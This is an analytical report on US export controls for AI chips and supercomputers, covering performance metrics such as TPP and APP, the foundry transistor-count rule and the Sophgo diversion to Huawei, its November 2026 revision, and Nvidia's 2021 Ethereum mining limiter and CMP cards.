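The table lists the peak speeds that chipmakers report. The fourth column gives the TPP each chip would have if it could do only 64-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | 64-bit speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | TPP from 64-bit speed alone | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 4,992 | 620 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 66.9 | 15,830 | 4,280 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200, Blackwell (2024) | About 40 | 36,000 | About 2,600 | 3A090.a |
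| Nvidia B300, Blackwell (2025) | About 1.2 | About 56,000 | About 80 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI250X (2021) | 95.7 | 6,130 | 6,120 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI300A (2023) | 122.6 | 15,690 | 7,850 | 3A090.a |
| NEC Vector Engine 30A (2022) | 4.9 | 314 | 314 | Not covered |
| PEZY-SC4s (2025) | 24.6 | 1,570 | 1,570 | Not covered |

The two AMD chips power the Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers. Both would fall under 3A090.a on their 64-bit speed alone. Since TPP multiplies speed by bit length, any chip that reaches 75 TFLOPS at 64 bits has a TPP of at least 4,800, even if it is useless for AI.

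The last two chips were built mainly for science. NEC's vector engine applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, which suits weather and fluid simulations. It has HBM, like an AI accelerator, but its TPP is a fifth of the lowest threshold. The chip from the Japanese company PEZY has a TPP only 2% below 1,600, probably by coincidence. Its density is about 2.8, so PEZY could raise the TPP to about 1,780 on a die of the same size before the entry covered the chip.

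TPP is least helpful for a machine like Anton 3, which the US company D. E. Shaw Research built to simulate the movement of proteins and other molecules. Its chips have fixed circuits that calculate the force between two atoms from their positions, using only as many bits as each step needs. In 2021 its designers reported simulation speeds roughly a hundred times those of general-purpose supercomputers. The circuits multiply and add, but the company publishes no speed in ordinary operations, and it is unclear how much of this work counts as multiply-accumulate. The clearest reason to leave Anton out of an AI rule is that nobody can reprogram those circuits to run a neural network.

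A rule that exempted scientific chips based on the ratio of their 64-bit to 16-bit speed could also exempt chips with as much total processing performance (TPP) as an AI accelerator. The ratio is 25% for the MI250X, 12.5% for the MI300A, 7% for the H100 and well under 0.1% for the B300, so a 10% threshold would sort these chips as their makers market them. But it would exempt the MI300A, whose TPP is within 1% of the H100's. The ratio reflects how the designer divided the chip between the two precisions, and a large chip can be fast at both.

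### Adjusted peak performance

The older US control on computers looks only at 64-bit arithmetic. It uses adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …, with one term for each processor

Adjusted Peak Performance multiplies each processor's peak 64-bit speed in TFLOPS (R) by a weight (W), which is 0.9 for vector processors, such as NEC's, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines reached a higher share of their peak speed on the work that concerned officials. The earlier measure, MTOPS, had greatly overstated the performance of computers built from ordinary processors, and exporters sometimes needed a maker's confidential design details to calculate it.

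An exporter adds up the processors in a machine only if special hardware joins them, and standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand do not count. In the guide's examples, an ordinary server with four processors scores 0.00624 weighted teraflops, and so does a cluster of any number of these servers on Ethernet. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed scores 6.39 because Cray joined them with its own network. That is about a thousand times the score of a cluster of 1,024 of the servers, which has the same number of processors.

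ECCN 4A003 covers computers whose adjusted peak performance (APP) exceeds a set limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised that limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because large business servers with 32 processors were approaching it. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted these servers for their databases. The Wassenaar countries expected the new limit to last "a few years". The change took effect 15 months after the countries had agreed on it, partly because it had to wait 60 days after a report to Congress.

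The scores of AMD's server processors have risen quickly. According to AMD (2026), the best first-generation EPYC processor scores 0.25 weighted teraflops, and the current best scores 5.39. An EPYC server holds at most two processors, and two of the current best together still score less than a sixth of the limit.

APP is a poor guide to AI performance. Eight H100s joined by Nvidia's own links score about 160 weighted teraflops at the 0.3 weight, well over the limit. Eight B300s, which have three and a half times the TPP, score about 3. Google's TPUs have no 64-bit units, so their APP is zero. A rule that relied on APP alone would restrict older AI servers but not the fastest ones.

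A commenter on the 2022 rule asked whether TPP or APP applied to exports to China. BIS replied that TPP measures the performance of a single chip and APP that of a whole computer, and that one product can exceed both limits. It added paragraph 4A003.z for computers that fall under 4A003 and also meet the AI chip thresholds.

### The 2022 definition of a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also introduced a control on use. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS.) This volume equals that of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, and it may include adjacent floors and the empty space between racks. The Bureau's *Definitions of Terms* still gave the same figures in August 2026.

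The 100-petaflop threshold was close to the peak performance of China's fastest publicly known supercomputers. Only two Chinese machines on the 2022 TOP500 supercomputer lists exceeded it: Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, at 125 petaflops, and Tianhe-2A in Guangzhou, at 101.

About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. It would take more than 80,000 B300s to do that, but each B300 reaches about 80 TFLOPS at 32 bits. About 2,500 of them, which fit in about 35 racks, therefore reach the 32-bit limit. Many AI clusters are supercomputers under the definition as a result, and the 32-bit limit lets it cover clusters of chips that have almost no 64-bit speed.

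An operator could try to escape by spreading the machines out. With B300s, that would mean averaging at most six chips per rack-sized space, counting empty spaces, while a single standard server holds eight. The extra floor space and cabling would be expensive, though probably not prohibitive for a state.

A note to the definition describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" cores. A commenter asked whether all the hardware and software therefore had to depend on each other, and whether the type of network mattered. BIS answered that the note was a general description and added no requirement. It had in mind thousands of cores working in parallel in one place, joined by a fast network "such as Infiniband or Ethernet", not computers linked over long distances by the internet. Exporters may ignore both of those networks when they calculate APP, so a cluster of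 ordinary servers could have a tiny APP and still count as a supercomputer.

The internet exclusion suits tightly linked simulations, where each part of the machine needs results from its neighbours thousands of times a second. It is less suitable for AI because several data centres can now train one model together. An AI treaty that used this definition would need a different rule for linked sites.

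### Ordinary parts in a supercomputer

An exporter needs a licence to send certain items to China if it knows they will be used in a supercomputer there, or in building, running or repairing one. BIS extended this rule in 2023 to the other countries under a US arms embargo. No licence exception applies, even for replacement parts. BIS normally refuses applications, except for some users with headquarters in the United States or an allied country.

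The items can be ordinary. One commenter warned that the rule could stop the shipment of a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer, and asked BIS to identify the items that really concerned it. BIS replied that its definition of a supercomputer already had clear technical limits. Those limits describe the supercomputer and not its parts, so the reply did not address the commenter's request.

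BIS's answer about storage was also unclear. A commenter asked the agency to confirm that a separate cabinet of disk drives was not a supercomputer component. BIS disagreed, then wrote that such equipment was not controlled because it was neither a computer nor a component of one, and in the next sentence called it a component. It then said the rule was meant for parts such as a chip in a server that goes into a supercomputer. A cautious exporter would probably ask for a written ruling.

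Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy parts for a modest computer and later quietly enlarge it past 100 petaflops. A signed statement about how the parts would be used would then be out of date. BIS said it did not expect a statement from every computer user in China, but exporters should consider everything they learn in the normal course of business. It also promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to its Entity List, which parts suppliers can check much more easily than the size of a customer's machine.

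### Server processors with matrix units

CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, used to be far too slow at matrix arithmetic to matter for AI controls. Some designers have added matrix units to them so that servers can run AI models without a separate accelerator. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, examined more than 900 AI chip products against the rules as they stood in 2024. It found 13 Intel Xeon server CPUs that appeared to need notification under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, and four chips that might need a full licence: three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1.

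CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to cover CPUs. BIS left them out of its list of example chips in 3A090 but named them in a separate anti-terrorism entry that it updated at the same time. Tesla's D1 chip is a weak example of a false alarm because Tesla built it to train driving software.

CPU data sheets rarely give speed in trillions of operations per second, so CSET calculated it by multiplying operations per core per clock cycle, the number of cores and the clock speed. A CPU has several clock speeds, and BIS has not said which to use. CSET used the highest speed that all cores can reach at the same time, when the manufacturer lists it.

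This choice can determine how a chip is classified. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each with a matrix unit that performs 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. Its applicable die area is about 1,526 square millimetres.

| Clock speed | Operations per second | TPP | Density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 GHz (all cores boosted) | 380 trillion | 3,040 | 2.0 | 3A090.b |
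| 1.9 GHz (base) | 249 trillion | 1,990 | 1.3 | Not covered |

CSET's choice fits the rule better because BIS asks for the highest speed theoretically possible. Intel's later Xeon 6980P, with 128 such cores, comes to about 6,700 at its boosted speed and about 4,200 at its base speed. The boosted figure puts this general-purpose server processor in the same class as an H100.

CPUs without matrix units stay below the thresholds. AMD's highest APP, 5.39, corresponds to a 64-bit speed of about 18 TFLOPS and a TPP of about 1,150, and the TPP is much the same at lower precisions. On the Xeon 8592+, the matrix units raise the TPP eightfold but don't change the APP.

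CSET gave arguments for and against controlling the exempted CPUs. Chinese companies could use them to run finished models, which would free their scarce AI chips for training. Alibaba Cloud advertised Xeons for running models, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. But a control might push Chinese buyers towards domestic CPUs, and Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. CSET expected Intel and AMD to respond quickly by switching off the matrix units in versions for China. Intel had already switched off another feature in a 2021 desktop processor.

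When the maker permanently disables a CPU's matrix unit, the chip loses most of its value for AI but hardly any for databases or web pages. This makes the control on CPUs less burdensome than the one on GPUs. The CPU control would work even better if BIS published a standard clock speed for the calculation, as CSET recommended.

Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) are harder to measure. The 2006 guide to APP warned that an exporter might need the maker's confidential information, and that the score would probably depend on the maker's experience of fitting 64-bit circuits onto the chip. A commenter on the 2022 rule similarly complained that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate. BIS considered that its new formula settled the matter. An exporter can count the chip's ready-made multipliers, but the formula gives no method for counting those a designer can build from the chip's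 general-purpose logic.

### Shared machines and diverging chips

National laboratories and AI companies now buy many of the same chips. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, for Argonne National Laboratory. Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, produces national weather forecasts and has also trained Apertus, a family of language models released in 2025.

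Scientific computing centres also run AI workloads now. The European weather centre has run an AI forecasting model alongside its physics model since February 2025. The AI model learned from decades of past weather and uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics model. It is therefore not suspicious for a weather service to run neural networks on Blackwell GPUs.

AI and scientific chips are becoming less alike. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. The B300 is the extreme case of this trend. AMD has split its MI400 series, with the MI455X for large AI systems and the MI430X, which keeps 64-bit hardware, for machines such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Discovery.

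This could make scientific chips easier to recognise, but it won't necessarily exempt them from the AI rules. AMD also markets the MI430X for AI, and laboratories want to run AI models on it. A chip below the thresholds would lack low-precision speed that its buyers now ask for.

Software also makes scientific chips harder to tell apart from AI accelerators. Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026 does about 33 TFLOPS in its 64-bit hardware. Nvidia advertises up to 200 TFLOPS for matrix multiplication, which it gets by splitting each 64-bit number into shorter pieces, multiplying those on the AI units and adding up the results. At the 0.3 weight, Rubin's APP is about 10 using the first figure and 60 using the second. The 2006 guide says that a rating should not depend on software, which favours the lower figure, but also that an exporter should count the results a programmer actually gets, so BIS would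 have to choose between the two.

### What false alarms cost research

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified restricting both supercomputing and AI by saying that China used supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI for military decisions and surveillance. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres. High 64-bit speed is therefore an additional reason to control a chip's export to China. Exempting scientific chips would help the weapons designers that the rule targets, because weapons designers run simulations on the same kinds of machine as climate researchers.

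Such controls have had mixed results. In 2015 the United States added the university that built Tianhe-2 to its Entity List, after finding that the university had used American processors in machines believed to serve nuclear weapons work. The government also refused Intel a licence to supply the planned upgrade. The upgrade came about two years late and nearly doubled the machine's peak speed. It used Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's, which gave a Chinese chip design its first large customer. Chinese centres have also stopped entering their fastest machines in the TOP500, so foreign researchers and governments know less about them.

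BIS estimated in 2022 that the chip controls would add 1,600 licence applications a year and the supercomputer rule would add five. These figures leave out projects that researchers drop because they expect a refusal or cannot wait for a decision. One commenter feared that the accompanying limits on Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers would discourage joint research with Chinese universities and the recruitment of Chinese students. BIS replied that it did not intend to deter research that raised no security concerns, and pointed to guidance it had already published. A university lawyer who is unsure of the rule may still advise against a project without any official learning of it.

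The argument for restricting scientific chips is weaker outside China. The chip controls also cover countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where the main worry is resale or remote use by Chinese companies. A laboratory there that orders MI300As for chemistry may have to get a licence before its grant ends.

Relief based on purchase size would help such a laboratory more than an exemption for scientific chips. A university cluster of 100 H100s has a 64-bit peak of about 6.7 petaflops, a fifteenth of the supercomputer threshold, and could not train a leading AI model in a reasonable time. Officials would still have to check that the machines stayed where the university said they were, and that several small orders did not end up in one building.

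## Judging a design at the foundry

A foundry has to judge a chip before it exists, from layout files and the customer's description of the product, whereas an exporter can classify a finished chip from its data sheet. BIS has treated foundries as a checkpoint since October 2023 because only a few factories can make fast AI chips, while far more companies can design them. The early version of the check did not stop TSMC, the largest foundry, from making dies that ended up in Huawei's AI accelerators, and BIS wrote a stricter version in January 2025.

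### What a foundry cannot see

BIS (2025) described the foundry's difficulties when explaining the stricter rule. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse confidential material such as the design file. Even with permission, an engineer will struggle to work out a chip's speed from the file, which describes the shapes on each layer of the silicon. TPP depends on how many multiply-accumulate units run at once and on the clock speed, and the customer can change both after manufacture.

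Packaging adds to the problem. Many customers send their finished wafers to a separate company, called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), which cuts out the dies, tests them and packages them. A customer can order modest dies from the foundry and have the OSAT join several of them with HBM. TPP applies to the finished package, so dies that were below the thresholds at the foundry can become a chip well above them.

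Under the 2023 guidance, a foundry had to look more closely at any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the thresholds, and the guidance didn't help foundries with those. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,830. A chip with 49 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor would have a TPP of about 9,700, twice the 4,800 threshold.

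### The Sophgo orders

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, also designs the Ascend AI accelerators. US rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B.

The die had reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in an August 2026 letter to BIS that TSMC had produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. Sophgo ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Moolenaar said that there were millions of dies and that Huawei had also used them in the Ascend 910C, which joins two in one package. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

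Sophgo was a plausible customer because it sold its own AI chips. It had taken over the AI products of Bitmain, the mining-machine maker, which had bought chips from TSMC for years. *Culpium's TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* (2025) reports that DSET, a research institute in Taipei, had described the connection between Bitmain, Sophgo and Huawei in August 2024, two months before the TechInsights finding. A TSMC engineer who recognised Sophgo's die as an AI chip would still not have known that it was Huawei's.

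Sophgo and its affiliates were among 16 companies that BIS added to its Entity List in January 2025, 14 under China and two under Singapore. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. In August 2026, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential" and added that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

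### The 2025 rule as a procedure

BIS based the new rule on facts that a customer can't easily misstate. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the packager. The packager also mounts any HBM beside the die, so it is unlikely to miss it.

The foundry must begin with a presumption, an assumption that stands until it has an accepted reason to drop it. It presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The steps are:

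1. Check the process. The rule covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, and any with non-planar transistors. Other chips are outside it.
2. Check the designer. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as authorised, the presumption falls.
3. If not, find out who will package the chip. It must be the foundry itself, at a site outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, or a packager that BIS has approved.
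4. Count the transistors in the final package. If there are fewer than 30 billion, the company that packages the chip attests to this and the presumption falls, with or without HBM.
5. If there are 30 billion or more, check for HBM. A package without it passes with fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, and with fewer than 40 billion from 2029.
6. If the presumption still stands, treat the chip as 3A090.a and follow the licence requirements for that class.

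BIS gave no figure for 2028. The limit of 35 billion presumably carries over, although a literal reading would return it to 30 billion for that year.

BIS's original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers are a separate group with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies. Neither group can include a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Authorised designers must give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it has sold them. The foundry also completes a questionnaire on whether the designer is a genuine company, whether it is on a US blacklist, and whether anything looks odd, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying.

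Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but *BIS's Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer is authorised only for 180 days from its application. If BIS takes longer to decide, the designer must rely on the transistor count or get a licence.

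### How to count the transistors

Under the rule, the foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. It doesn't need access to the design file, so a confidentiality clause doesn't prevent the estimate.

The result is usually too high, because designers don't fill a die that densely. Published estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process range from about 138 million to 171 million transistors per square millimetre. At those densities, the 814-square-millimetre H100 would count as having between 112 and 139 billion transistors, though it actually has 80 billion. The definition does not name a source for the density figure, and the choice of source can matter for a chip near the limit.

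The table applies the rule, as it stood before November 2026, to three chips whose designers BIS has neither approved nor authorised. It uses transistor densities of 138 million per square millimetre at 5 nanometres and 216 million at 3 nanometres.

| | Phone processor | Mining chip | Small AI die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 3 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| Area (square millimetres) | 109 | 30 (assumed) | 136 |
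| Estimated transistors | 24 billion | 4 billion | 19 billion |
| TPP | A few hundred | 0 | 2,640 |
| Actual class if sold for data centres | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| Result with approved packaging | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The phone processor is the XRING O1, launched by the Chinese company Xiaomi in 2025. Xiaomi gives its actual transistor count as 19 billion. The mining chip represents the one in Bitmain's Antminer S21 Pro. Bitmain doesn't publish the chip's area, but it would still pass at seven times the assumed area. The chips in one S21 Pro have about 800 billion transistors in total, but the rule counts each package separately.

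BIS added performance density to catch designs like the small AI die, which is a sixth of an H100. The die passes the transistor test even with HBM beside it, although BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. Passing doesn't change the die's classification, so a foundry that knows its TPP must still treat it as 3A090.a, but one that doesn't know the TPP no longer has to presume that it is.

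If the customer had two of these dies packaged together, the package would have an estimated 37 billion transistors and would fail. From 2029 it would pass if it had no HBM, and its TPP would be about 5,280. At the higher density estimate of 171 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate would be 46 billion transistors and the package would fail.

The limit also becomes looser as designers get more speed from each transistor. A chip that counts as 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,000 at the A100's ratio of speed to area, 4,200 at the H100's and 7,500 at the B300's. At 40 billion, the B300's ratio gives about 10,000. BIS scheduled the higher limits for ordinary chips, which are also growing, and the ban on HBM above 30 billion makes the larger chips less useful for AI. Even so, a drafter who raises a transistor limit should check how much TPP the extra transistors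 can now provide.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. The 910B's compute die measures about 665 square millimetres. At about 91 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, it counts as having about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. Sophgo also could not have become an approved or authorised designer, because its headquarters are in China.

### What the industry objected to

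In its March 2025 comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for an exemption for all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were far below the limit and unlikely to be used for AI training. In case BIS was worried about small dies with HBM, the association suggested a narrower exemption, covering only chips of that size without HBM or an equivalent, such as direct links between dies. At the H100's ratio of speed to area, a 10-billion-transistor chip would have a TPP of about 1,400, below every threshold in 3A090. At the B300's ratio it would have about 2,500, so the narrower exemption is safer. It would exempt mining chips but not the Xiaomi phone processor.

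The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each customer typically gets a few hundred dies per design. The association proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred of the small AI dies would together have the TPP of 100 H100s, which is too little to train a leading model. Officials would still have to watch for customers who returned every month or ordered under several names.

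Test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process are a simpler case, because the foundry is also the user and there is no customer to mislead it. The foundry sends the chips to a packager and gets them back, and the association asked BIS to leave them out.

The association also complained about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry must have the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers. The packager has not yet received the dies, so it can only attest to a planned package, and it depends on the foundry for technical details. The association therefore wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packagers. Some check would then have to take place when the finished chip leaves the packager, when someone can count the dies and see the memory.

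Designers also fill empty parts of a chip with dummy transistors that do nothing, because an even pattern is easier to manufacture. The association asked BIS not to count them. BIS's formula uses only area and density, so it counts an area of dummies as working circuits. Excluding them would make the count fairer, but the foundry would have to look inside the design, which the formula was meant to avoid.

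BIS expected the rule to add only 375 licence applications a year. Designers in Taiwan and the allied countries provide most of the foundries' revenue, and the rule let them continue without a licence in return for reporting.

### The dispute over the licence requirement

The foundry rule sets how a foundry must classify a chip, but the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same week and abandoned in May 2025. After that, a foundry could argue that a chip for an unvetted designer in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence, even though the chip was presumed to be 3A090.a.

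Several members of Congress objected in the summer of 2026. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to deal with Chinese companies' subsidiaries that order custom chips from foundries, the Miami Herald reported. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had accidentally removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. She also pointed out that in June BIS had uploaded guidance under a file name that referred to the foundry rule, then renamed the file. The guidance didn't mention the problem.

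Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, approved of the decision to abandon the Diffusion Rule but saw the same gap. He asked BIS to confirm that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or to write a separate one. As far as he knew, TSMC and the other foundries had kept following the rule. Neither he nor Warren identified a shipment that got through because of the gap, and Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any.

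### The November 2026 change

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, so the licence requirement again depends on the destination and the buyer's parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security also closed the transistor-count route to designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

*이 (2026), in 美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean trade press, says that a designer can be barred from the route because of either its own location or its parent's headquarters. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass, like the small AI die in the table above. South Korean firms are worried about losing business, because small designers without approved status had relied on this route and six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean.

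| Where the designer or its parent is based | Approved or authorised status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and listed allied countries | Authorised now, must apply after 31 December 2026 | Accepted |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand | Only if BIS approves the company | No longer accepted |
| Other countries where AI chips need a licence, such as Saudi Arabia | Only if BIS approves the company | No longer accepted |
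| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Not available | No longer accepted |

A Chinese designer now needs a licence for all three chips in the earlier example. The change catches the AI die, which previously passed, but it also creates two false alarms. The phone processor and the mining chip are presumed to be AI accelerators, and neither a low TPP nor a low transistor count is enough to rebut that presumption. BIS can still grant a licence, but Xiaomi would have to wait for a decision on a chip that 3A090 does not cover.

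The rule is weaker against a company that hides its owners. A front company in an allied country may look like an authorised designer, and one in a country outside the groups can still use the transistor count. In both cases the foundry has to discover the Chinese parent, mainly through the questionnaire and its own enquiries. The deadline of 31 December 2026 will help with fronts in allied countries, because they will then have to apply to BIS and disclose their ownership.

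### Mining firms as foundry customers

According to Culpium, a newsletter on the chip industry, the mining company Bitmain was at one point among TSMC's biggest customers, partly because miners would buy wafers whatever the yield (the share of dies that work). Defects matter less in a mining chip than in most others because its hashing pipelines work independently, so the chip can still mine if a few are faulty.

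TSMC planned in 2024 to make chips for Bitmain at its new factory in Arizona, which had federal funding, but then dropped the plan. In January 2025 Culpium, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC would start making chips there that quarter for another mining company, Bitdeer. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the report. Bitdeer has its registered base in Singapore and began as a division of Bitmain. Its head, Wu Jihan, co-founded Bitmain and left after a dispute with his co-founder, partly because he disagreed with the company's move into AI. Culpium found no clear link between Bitdeer and Huawei, but a DSET researcher said that Bitdeer's ties to Bitmain called for scrutiny.

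On an earnings call that week, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said, in Culpium's paraphrase, that the US government was mainly worried about AI chips going to places like China, and that TSMC had the technical competence to tell an AI chip from a mining chip. The claim is credible for Bitcoin chips, because an engineer allowed to see the design should recognise the repeated hashing circuits. The Sophgo affair doesn't disprove it, since TSMC's failure there was in not identifying whose AI chip it was making. The claim would be less credible for a Pearl mining chip, which would contain the same kind of circuits as an AI accelerator.

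The November 2026 rule makes little use of this kind of expertise. Bitmain, which is based in Beijing, can't become an approved designer, so TSMC needs a licence to ship Bitmain's chips even if every engineer involved agrees that they only compute hashes. Bitdeer can apply for approval but can no longer rely on a transistor count. Block, a US payments company that also designs Bitcoin mining chips, was on BIS's first list of approved designers, so its chips pass without a transistor count.

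## Building a limit on use into the chip

Export licences and foundry checks apply before a chip reaches its user. A maker can also build a restriction into the product, so that it does one job well and another badly. Nvidia did this on a large scale in 2021, when it slowed Ethereum mining on new gaming cards and sold miners a separate line of cards.

### The mining limiter

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of the total. Nvidia's own figures are questionable, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the company $5.5 million in 2022 for not telling investors how much an earlier mining boom had raised its gaming sales.

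In February 2021, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. NVIDIA didn't list the attributes, but the algorithm, Ethash, steadily makes small reads from random places in memory, whereas a game's memory use changes with the scene.

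Since each hash needs 8,192 bytes, the 3060's memory bandwidth of 360 billion bytes per second allows about 44 million hashes per second. The limiter reduced that to about 22 million.

According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter acted only on Ethash and similar algorithms. Miners could therefore still mine other currencies at full speed. But Ethereum was the main reason miners bought GPUs, so slowing Ethereum mining removed most of the attraction. Limiting dozens of other currencies would have required recognising many more patterns, each with some risk of slowing a game or scientific program by mistake. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that the limit did not apply to cards already sold.

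| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter |
| Mid-March 2021 | A driver that Nvidia released for developers removes the limit in some configurations |
| Spring 2021 | Driver 466.27 reinstates the limit, and Nvidia extends it to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards |
| August 2021 | Mining software recovers about 70% of full speed |
| May 2022 | Mining software reaches full speed |
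| September 2022 | Ethereum gives up mining |

Nvidia had said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware protected the limiter. The limiter first failed because of Nvidia's own mistake. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that the company admitted the March driver contained code meant for internal development. Outsiders defeated the limiter completely a little over 14 months after the launch, and Ethereum happened to stop needing miners four months later.

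The limiter did gamers little direct harm because it did not slow games, though owners who mined while their computers were idle lost about half of that income. The benefit is harder to establish. Nvidia cards sold for about three times their list price in May 2021 and one and a half times in July, according to the German website 3DCenter. But the price of Ethereum had roughly halved in between, China had begun closing mines, and most cards in use had no limiter.

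### The separate mining cards

Nvidia called its mining cards CMP, for Cryptocurrency Mining Processor. They had no display outputs, which improved airflow and let miners pack them more densely. Nvidia said the cards used chips that did not meet GeForce specifications, and so did not reduce the supply for gamers. The lack of display outputs also meant that gamers could not use the cards after the mining boom.

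The early models were poor value. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared Nvidia's figures for them with miners' figures for gaming cards. The CMP 90HX made 86 million hashes per second at 320 watts, while the RTX 3070 gaming card made 62 million at 117 watts, about twice the hash rate per watt. AnandTech thought the 90HX would be worth buying at around $600. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, gives its average price in 2021 as $1,400 to $1,700.

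Nvidia reported $550 million of CMP revenue over four quarters, with only $24 million in the last. From this revenue and assumed shares for each model, Xing estimates that Nvidia sold roughly 460,000 to 640,000 cards, which is probably an underestimate. Even so, if both estimates are about right, Nvidia sold fewer CMP cards in a year than the number of cards miners and speculators bought in the first quarter of 2021. Miners had little reason to prefer a card that mined less efficiently and that nobody else would want later.

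### What the CMP 170HX could still do

The fastest mining card, the CMP 170HX, contains the same GA100 chip as Nvidia's A100 accelerator. The reviewer niconiconi took one apart and reported in *All GB/s without FLOPS* that its circuit board was almost identical to that of the 40-gigabyte A100. Miners paid $4,000 to $5,000 for the card in 2021, and after Ethereum mining ended it sold second-hand in China for $400 to $500, according to OSnews.

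Nvidia kept the memory bandwidth, which Ethash needs, and limited nearly everything else that an AI or scientific user would want. The table combines Xing's tests with the card's specifications.

| Function | Chip without the limit | Card as sold |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 12.6 TFLOPS | 0.39 TFLOPS |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 6.3 TFLOPS | 3% of that or less |
| 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch, a common AI program | About 200 TFLOPS with the matrix units | 6.3 TFLOPS |
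| Memory | 80 GB | 8 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 1,500 GB/s | The same |
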